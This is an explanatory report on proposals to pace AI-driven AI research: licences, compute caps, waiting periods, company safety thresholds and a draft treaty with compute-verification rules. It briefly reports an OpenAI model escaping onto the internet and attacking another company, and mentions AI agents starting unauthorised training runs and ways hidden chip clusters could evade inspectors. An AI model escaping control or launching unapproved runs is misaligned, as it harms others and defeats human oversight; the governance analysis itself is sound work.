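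| 5 | Completes the whole loop of recursive self-improvement | In principle, no unsupervised development; maximum security and joint international assessment for every experiment |

The scheme adds four "gates". They restrict what an AI may modify, control its access to key resources, prevent one system from running every stage of the loop, and require human approval for every major change before deployment. The third gate is the most useful. If the same AI proposes a change, makes it and judges the result, it can go wrong without anyone noticing, but a separate evaluator might catch the error. Developers could adopt this rule now, at modest cost.

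Sorting real projects into tiers is harder. AlphaEvolve belongs in the second tier because people set the goal and wrote the evaluator. The Darwin Gödel Machine probably belongs in the third because it proposed and made changes to its own structure. The scheme would thus place heavier duties on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a two-week academic experiment, than on AlphaEvolve, which helps train Gemini.

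Anthropic's position is less clear because it depends on what "carries out" means. If the term covers only work that AI leads, which was about a quarter of Anthropic's model research in August 2026, the company was below the fourth tier. If it also covers work that people and AI do together, Anthropic needed a licence. A regulator could settle this with a better definition, but would still depend on someone to rate thousands of tasks.

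### A cap on research compute

Tiers also don't limit how much research a company does. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making AI more capable. Their system works as follows:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who or what started it, which chips it used and for how long.
2. It converts the different chips into a common unit and classifies each job as capabilities work or something else.
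3. It publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capabilities work.
4. An outside auditor checks the report.

In one example, a company without a cap spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and another 2% on customer conversations that it later uses for training. The cap reduces this total from 66% to 20%. The share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and safety-type research and monitoring for misuse each grow from 4% to 11%. The company keeps all its chips and can earn more from them, so the cap is much easier to accept than switching them off.

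A cut from 66% to 20% leaves capabilities research with 30% of its former compute. If progress depends on the square root of labour times the square root of experiments, as Cotra assumes, it would continue at roughly 55% of its former pace with the same amount of labour. But AI systems that do research also use compute, which counts towards the cap. If they did all the labour and its quantity also fell to 30%, the pace would fall to roughly 30%.

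The effect wouldn't last unless regulators kept tightening the cap. If the company's total compute doubled every year, 20% of it would equal 66% of today's total after about 21 months. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent disaster, so they want governments to use the delay to set up something more durable.

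Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit isn't robust enough for a binding cap, which would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that auditors could limit the error to about 6% even then by adding further checks. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company under a 20% cap might report 20% but use 26%, which is 30% more than allowed. Under a 15% cap, the same error would let it use 40% more than allowed. The 6% figure is also an estimate for a system that companies haven't built yet.

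The main weaknesses are that a company could do the work on computers its own records don't cover, or put capabilities research under another label. Dean and Larsen would first put the reports in SB 53's safety frameworks and later in financial disclosures, where false statements carry more serious liability. Clymer and colleagues want developers to be able to detect AI agents that start training runs without permission, and the logs would also help with this if they recorded which agent started each job.

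### Is it safety, a product or capabilities research?

Dean and Larsen count any compute that makes AI more capable, even if the same work also improves safety, but they admit that they can't define this precisely. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) offer a fuller definition. They want it to meet two requirements: restricting these activities should slow progress substantially, even when companies reframe their work to avoid the restriction, and reasonable experts should agree on most cases.

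Westover and Sheffield would not count everything an AI company does, although that would meet all these aims. They think companies should be able to use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and that access for outside customers spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. So they exclude categories such as "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they care little about activities that need hardly any compute.

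Some safety research is fairly easy to classify under these principles. A team that searches a finished model for signs of deception isn't making it more capable, so its work should be exempt. Anthropic's experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one is harder to classify. The purpose was safety, but a good answer would also help a company train models on problems that people can't grade, so the work should probably count.

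Product work divides in a similar way. A new app for an existing model is exempt. A method that lets the model write code twice as fast helps customers, but also doubles the output of the AI agents in the company's own laboratories. Because the developer's intention is a poor guide in such cases, the auditor would have to ask whether the company could use the result in its research.

Dean and Larsen list generating and filtering training data among the central examples of capabilities work. That would include writing a million worked mathematics problems for the next model, but not writing a million examples of dangerous requests to train a filter that blocks them. If one program produced both, the auditor could divide the program's compute between the two purposes, but the company would have a strong incentive to exaggerate the share used for the filter.

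Counting too little or too much research towards the cap can do harm. In Dean and Larsen's example, 11% of compute goes to research outside the cap. If half of that improved capabilities, the true share would be 25.5% instead of 20%, even if every log entry were accurate. A strict auditor can also do harm, because every safety project that counts towards the cap competes for chips with work that improves the company's next model, and a company in a race will be tempted to cut the safety project. Westover and Sheffield's preference for counting too much is right for slowing AI, but it could also slow the research that is supposed to use the extra time.

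They suggest dropping the narrow exemptions if these prove too hard to judge. This would make the auditor's job easier but worsen the problem for safety research. A separate, smaller allowance for research with both purposes might be a better compromise, because it would limit the damage from misclassification without making safety teams compete with everyone else.

### A compulsory wait

Amodei's speed limit would delay each round of recursive self-improvement without restricting its size. A company that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one. Amodei calls this "a control rod", like those in Fermi's uranium pile in Chicago.

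The effect depends on how long a cycle takes. Suppose a new model would normally need 60 days to produce its successor. If research stopped during a 75-day wait, the cycle would take 135 days, and progress would continue at 44% of its former pace. A 300-day cycle would grow to 375 days, and progress would continue at 80% of its former pace. If each cycle doubled the quality of the software, the wait would reduce annual growth from 68-fold to 6.5-fold in the first case, but only from 2.3-fold to 2.0-fold in the second. The rule therefore slows progress little when cycles are long and becomes more restrictive as they shorten, even if regulators never adjust it.

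However, research wouldn't stop, because the company could keep using its previous model. The table shows how a 75-day wait would affect the two cycles if the previous model did the same research at a fraction of the new model's speed.

| Speed of the older model | A 60-day cycle becomes | A 300-day cycle becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (research stops) | 135 days | 375 days |
| Half the new model's speed | 97.5 days | 337.5 days |
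| 80% of the new model's speed | 75 days | 315 days |

In the last row, the older model finishes the successor to the 60-day model on the day the wait ends, without any help from the new model. The company loses only 15 days.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found a similar effect in a much more detailed model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by only about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because the best model already in use was only slightly behind the new one. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention could keep up. Gould and Bostock quote his hope of gaining "even an extra year or two", but on their figures the wait alone would gain much less time than that.

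But the wait could still prevent the most extreme kind of acceleration. If AI does all the research and every improvement has to wait 75 days, each cycle of improvement takes at least 75 days. By Ord's proof, the software can't reach infinity in finite time, though it could still improve very fast. The proof requires every improvement to wait, whereas Amodei's rule covers only significantly stronger models. A series of small upgrades might never trigger the rule unless the regulator measured their combined effect.

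Anthropic has adopted a weaker version as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security teams can use it immediately, so even this short wait depends on distinguishing safety research from capabilities research. Amodei may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and safeguards.

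In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day wait woefully inadequate. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of recursive self-improvement (RSI) and a critical level of capability. Even if Anthropic did no research while it waited, six waits would add only 84 days.

Competition probably explains the short wait. Parekh reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waited 75 days while its rivals did not could lose most of its lead. A law would remove that disadvantage among American companies, but only if inspectors could tell which model was doing the research. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that even a waiting period requires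 audited records of compute, since a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break the rule.

### Preparing before the danger is clear

In July 2026, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 had signed by the time Fist and Khan wrote about it. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming can support the letter more easily.

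Fist and Khan argue for preparing on similar grounds. They would first identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks, then set thresholds for them after careful analysis. If progress crossed those thresholds, the government would encourage companies to move staff and compute into spreading existing AI, making models safer and protecting society against misuse. They worry that without such plans, politicians facing a sudden crisis would choose a much cruder measure, such as a proposed ban on data centres, which would also stop AI from being useful elsewhere in the economy.

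This is a convincing reason to log compute and train inspectors now, since both would be useful even if progress stayed slow, but it doesn't determine when a cap or a wait should begin. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks governments will probably try to pace AI eventually, and that they will adopt a flawed method unless someone works out a better one first.

Others want limits immediately. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers have made it safe (Brakel, 2026, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) proposes pausing AI research as soon as possible while seeking a deal with China, because making superintelligence safe may take many years. Amodei considers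 a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that American rules would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. This is plausible while China is behind and depends partly on American work, but much less so if China catches up. In that case, a lasting limit would require some form of cross-border inspection.

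### Capture and lost benefits

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means regulation that an industry or its largest companies have shaped for their own benefit. Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (*National Review*, 2026) also reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

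This criticism applies to some rules more than others. A licence that takes months of paperwork favours companies with large legal departments. A cap on the share of compute could be even harder on newcomers, because OpenAI can move chips from research to paying customers, whereas a start-up with no product might have to leave most of its chips idle. But a compulsory wait hurts the leading company most, because it has the newest model and competitors can catch up in the meantime.

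Exemptions can protect small companies. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an earlier proposal, would cover a model only if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and its developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. This would exempt nearly every start-up, but a newcomer with billions from investors and no customers would still face the problem of idle chips.

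Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic's role but reaches the opposite conclusion. Karpf thinks regulation can improve the industry's incentives, but objects to letting the industry police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. If the problem is that Anthropic designed the rules, Congress can have other people design them. Dropping the rules would let the leading companies set their own pace, which is what Karpf objects to.

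The objection about lost benefits is harder to answer. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right, a delay of even a few months could mean many more deaths. Advocates of reallocation can reply, in part, that chips moved out of capabilities research can run existing models for hospitals and biologists. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share available to customers more than doubles. This would preserve the benefits of present models, but not discoveries that require a better model.

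The size of that loss also depends on the rule's design. A 75-day wait before a company can use a model for AI research needn't delay the model's release to biologists. It might bring release forward, because a company that can't yet use a model to build its successor has more reason to sell it. Fist and Khan worry that companies already use their best models for weeks or months before the public can, and that faster progress would widen the gap in power. A wait that applied only to AI research would tend to narrow that gap.

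### Asking a court to stop the work

On 12 November 2026, several non-profit organisations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reports in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) that the suit relies on California's existing laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

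A court order could arrive sooner than an act of Congress, and it would be binding, unlike Anthropic's 14-day experiment. But the suit targets all frontier development, so an order would stop models that people had designed as well as those that AI had helped to build. It would normally bind only the five defendants, so other developers could continue. Using the leaders' warnings as evidence might also make executives more guarded about risks, and outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose.

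Judges generally have to word an injunction clearly enough for the defendant to know what it forbids. An order telling Anthropic to stop developing the most advanced models would not make clear whether its engineers could still fix a security flaw, retrain a misuse filter or generate data for a safety test. The court would have to decide those questions itself or appoint someone who could.

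## Have AI companies kept to the limits they set themselves?

For now, the main limits on using AI to build AI are those that companies set themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy with a threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic's policy is the fullest test of such limits, because the company has rewritten it several times and announced in November 2026 that it had reached its threshold.

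### Three thresholds

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI appears to have doubled the pace of progress | High: a model helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. Critical: a superhuman AI researcher, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Acceleration: AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at similar cost |
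| Evidence | Past trends, forecasts and staff judgement | OpenAI's own tests and its observed speed | Early-warning tests and Google's own rate of progress |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" |
| What must follow | Security research, logs of AI development, alignment tests and risk reports with outside review | High: safeguards before release. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger protection of the weights, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

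In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold over a period, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace fits two periods of growth into one, so the gain becomes 81-fold. Anthropic also requires that AI plausibly caused much of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

OpenAI's Critical threshold demands a halt, but it applies much later than Anthropic's threshold, which demands little. A company progressing at roughly double its earlier pace, as METR estimates Anthropic is, could carry on under OpenAI's rule. If a model generation took 20 weeks in 2024, the speed criterion would require one to take four weeks, and OpenAI could build three generations in three months before that criterion was met. A superhuman AI researcher would trigger the rule sooner, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is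 fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI doesn't define one.

Google's rules don't require it to stop development at either level. The company can keep developing a model without the safety case it would need for release, as long as it protects the weights adequately. It may consider its security adequate if its protections match those other developers use for similar models.

All three companies judge themselves. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, the company used outside evaluators for biology and hacking when it tested GPT-5.5, but none for self-improvement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest version, praises the stricter security but calls the new governance section thin.

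After an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this didn't count as Critical under OpenAI's framework, the company needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI has also concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. A threshold for self-improvement would raise the same problem, since a company that can't rule out a capability still has to decide whether to treat the model as having it.

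### Anthropic rewrites its commitment

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023 and added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. Until 2026, the company was committed to not training or deploying models without adequate safeguards.

The early lapses were small. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that hurried tests were worse. That reason is sensible, but Anthropic was still loosening a deadline it had just missed.

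On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced the entire policy. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the new version dropped the central commitment never to train a system without guaranteeing in advance that the safety measures were adequate. Kaplan said at the time that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop alone while competitors continued.

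In the policy's fuller version of this argument, if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

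Two conditional promises to delay remain. Anthropic will hold back a model that crosses the research threshold until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. The first condition is unlikely to hold while the leading American companies are only months apart, and the second requires good evidence about what happens inside rival companies. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it has not committed to doing so.

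Anthropic also revised the threshold. In April it clarified that "double" referred to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity. In July it excluded cases in which AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose the easy ideas had run out and progress would have slowed to half its old pace, but AI kept it from slowing. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, yet the threshold would not apply. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue without accelerating. This fits its aim of detecting the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement (RSI), but it means that AI could be doing most of the research at Anthropic without crossing the threshold.

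### Just under two

The revised threshold took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before Anthropic assessed its models for its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report's public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version, reviewed the section on automated research and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. But it objected that the public version made the acceleration look smaller than it was. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the numbers in the private version.

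"Less than a factor of two" is true of 1.97, but a reader could as easily have imagined 1.2. The 1.5% gap between 1.97 and the threshold of two is also far smaller than the error in any existing measurement of AI progress, so the figure couldn't show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not by July.

In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had found a different fault in Anthropic's February report. It objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before it could automate all of it. By autumn, Anthropic had to assess that possibility.

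Anthropic disclosed its changing view in the documents for its sale of shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

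Cotra had concluded on 6 November, from METR's public findings, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. It is reasonable for Anthropic to rely on expectations, because benchmark results describe research that has already taken place, and a company that waits for them will act late. But relying on expectations also makes the decision harder to check. METR could not publish forecasts for future models because Anthropic had redacted them, and Anthropic hasn't stated which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

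### What changed after the announcement

Outsiders can trace very little change to the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom. Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, but the July version of the policy was still in force.

Some of the measures the policy attaches to the threshold were already under way. Anthropic had launched its ambitious security research projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished another measure, an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, on 6 October, five weeks before the announcement. The policy also calls for an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. This would be a substantial change, but the policy makes it a goal rather than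 a condition for continuing research.

Outside review also becomes compulsory if a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and omits information readers would need to judge the risk. At least one independent reviewer must then see the full version. However, Anthropic based its November announcement partly on future models, and the day before, it had assessed its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as below the threshold. It is therefore unclear whether this requirement applies to any existing model.

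The 14-day wait and the six-week delay to pretraining, both announced on 30 November, were more tangible, but Amodei presented them as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he proposed, not as consequences of the policy. Anthropic has also begun working with evaluators inside the company, as he promised in September. 杨 (2026) adds in a Chinese news report, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, that the company has no plans to let Claude build its successors without substantial human oversight, and is considering changing its policy to preserve human control.

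There is no public evidence that Anthropic has broken the current version of its policy. It published its risk reports, gave METR access and announced that it had met the threshold before anyone could force it to. But in February it had removed the commitment that would have mattered most in November, which was to have adequate safeguards before it trained or deployed more models, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic might have met that condition anyway.

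### The case against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, critics published a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reports in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cite the February change. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want AI to advance faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

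Anthropic's defence is that stopping alone would hand the lead to less careful developers. It argued in its June report that "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead" (quoted in Goldstein, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Amodei adds that a leading company can start a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those competitors then often take an interest in it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

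The defence is strongest against a demand that Anthropic stop indefinitely while everyone else continues. It is weaker as a reason to have no binding limit, since Anthropic has shown it can postpone a training run by six weeks on its own. It also depends on Anthropic being more careful than its competitors, which any company can believe about itself.

The other two policies have similar escape clauses. OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections, as *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported. Google says some of its measures would protect society only if all relevant developers adopted them. Under such clauses, one careless company could give all the others a reason to lower their standards.

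### Why each company continues

A simple game with two companies, A and B, illustrates the incentive. Each decides whether to pause or continue without knowing what the other will do. Each cell lists the value of the outcome to A, then to B.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A penalty of more than 1 for continuing would make pausing the better choice for each company, whatever the other did.

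But these numbers apply only if a company wants to be the only one racing. Suppose instead that its leaders believe racing alone is dangerous for them too, so racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4. Each company now prefers to pause if the other does. If A thinks that B will pause with probability q, pausing is worth 3q on average, while continuing is worth 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q. Pausing is better if q is above one half, so A needs good evidence about what B will do more than it needs a penalty.

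Anthropic's conditional promises make sense in this second version of the game. In the first, a promise to pause if competitors do would not be credible, because the company would gain by breaking it. The critics are in effect accusing Anthropic of describing the dangers of the second version while behaving as if it were in the first.

The choice in the game is also final, whereas a company that pauses can start again. Lifland's proposed pause, for example, would give way to slow development if talks with China failed. A company loses little from a short pause even if nobody follows, which helps explain why Anthropic could announce one on its own. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not ad hoc decisions.

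### When pausing together may be illegal

Both companies could reach the better outcome by agreeing on it, but American antitrust law makes that risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may lawfully delay its own product, but competitors who agree to delay theirs look much like a cartel that restricts supply. Their customers keep paying for older models while the companies save the cost of competing.

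On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. The Associated Press reported the suit in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

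The subscribers have a difficult case if their only evidence is public statements. Courts generally require evidence of an actual agreement, and several executives can favour a slowdown without agreeing to one. Most of the companies also kept releasing new models. An actual agreement would be easier to challenge, and good intentions might not protect it in court. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. The justices held that competitors could not defend a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

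Altman's point holds for some kinds of cooperation. Companies can probably publish safety research or share ways of testing models with little legal risk. Pachocki's common limits would carry more legal risk, because competitors would have to agree on a numerical threshold and stop improving their products when they reached it.

In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would clarify which discussions the government considers acceptable, but it would not normally stop private plaintiffs such as the subscribers from suing. Companies that wanted to agree on a pause would therefore still need protection from Congress. They would not need an agreement if Congress ordered every company to wait.

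## Could countries check that others are keeping to a limit?

An act of Congress could make every American company pause, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). If China also paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. A lasting limit therefore has to cover every country able to build advanced AI, and governments that don't trust each other need a way to check that the others are complying.

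An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a global moratorium based on principles from nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe verification in great detail, even specifying how many chips an owner may keep without reporting them.

### The draft treaty

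The United States and China would lead the treaty through an Executive Council, which other states could join later. The council would act by consensus. A technical body would set the detailed rules, run the monitoring and collect information from members' intelligence agencies. Either the United States or China could veto its decisions.

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but inspectors never have to prove that a system meets this definition. The treaty presumes that anyone who breaks its training limits without permission is trying to build a superintelligence. This avoids the disputes over wording that Sanders and Casar's bill invites. The limits themselves are amounts of training compute:

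| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data in advance, uses only methods on an approved list, and needs the consent of both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and driverless cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

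The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. They describe all their numbers as guesses.

Four other sets of rules support the caps:

- Owners must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. They may still own the chips and run existing AI models on them.
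- Monitors follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility. Members normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside the treaty.
- Members forbid or supervise research that would make general AI more capable or much cheaper to train. The same applies to research on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across scattered computers. Work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis stays legal.
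- A country must open a suspected site within 24 hours if the council calls for a "challenge inspection". Each country faces at most 20 of these a year.

Members would normally begin with diplomacy and sanctions if a country breached the treaty. If those failed, they could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its hardware. A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

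The inspection rules have a serious gap because a challenge inspection needs the council's consensus. The United States and China are the council's only initial members, so each could block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the treaty. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries use their own intelligence services to verify compliance, and by letting a member act against an imminent threat before the council reviews the action. Even so, formal inspections would constrain smaller countries more than the United States and China, whose compliance matters most.

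Scher and colleagues admit other drawbacks. The world would give up benefits from better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. Governments could also misuse the power to centralise chips and track researchers, although the draft's supporters think a private company in sole control of a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom.

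### What inspectors can see

Chip production is the easiest part to monitor because so few companies can do it. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make them. Two or three companies dominate the specialised memory. But China is building its own supply chain, and Taiwan's disputed status would make it harder for Taiwan to join an agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

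Factory monitors can't account for chips that customers already own. The size of a hidden cluster mainly determines how easily others could find it. The table combines Scher and colleagues' assessments with their figure of 700 watts per H100. It assumes that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which they consider optimistic.

| H100 chips | Power used by the chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | How others might find the cluster |
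|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 3 hours | Satellite images, power lines, public reports |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Satellite images and other intelligence, probably |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Sales records, interviews and inspections; satellites help less |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Sales records, informers and black-market monitoring; difficult |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Owners may keep this many without declaring them |

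The largest data centres use as much electricity as a small city and give off heat that satellites can detect. Aluminium smelters use comparable amounts of power, so inspectors might still have to visit them to check that none contains a data centre. Small clusters may take longer to find. The treaty gives countries 120 days to declare every covered cluster, but the accompanying timetable allows about two years to find those with fewer than 100 chips.

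Smuggling makes sales records less reliable. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. A secret project that gathered 1% of them would have 1,000 to 10,000 chips and could exceed the treaty's upper limit in between 28 hours and 12 days.

Inspectors who find a data centre still have to work out whether its chips are training models or running existing ones for customers, which the treaty allows. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running models does, because the chips constantly exchange updates to the weights. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which would hamper training but leave customers largely unaffected. They could also measure power and network traffic, or demand a log of every job and rerun a sample to see whether the results match.

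Reinforcement learning makes this distinction less clear. When a model writes 64 solutions to a problem and trains on the nine correct ones, about 70% of the operations go into writing the solutions, which is the same kind of computation as answering customers' queries. A developer could do the writing on chips with slow connections between them and move only the results to a smaller cluster for training.

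Tamper-resistant mechanisms built into chips might eventually let inspectors monitor the chips remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing versions able to withstand a determined state would take two to five years. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the owner would have to switch the chips off. The draft gives inspectors less physical access to military and intelligence facilities. This makes it more acceptable to governments but weakens inspection where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

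### Why a research ban is harder to verify

The draft also restricts research, because better methods would make its training caps less effective. This research could be harder to detect than a large training run, which needs thousands of chips and megawatts of power, because developing a new training method may need only a few people and modest computers.

The treaty's exemptions would let a secret research team run many experiments. Sixteen H100s can train a small test model with 10²⁰ FLOP in less than two hours, so one undeclared cluster could run about 5,000 such experiments a year. Each would be far below the size that a developer has to report, and although the research would be illegal, inspecting the hardware would not reveal it.

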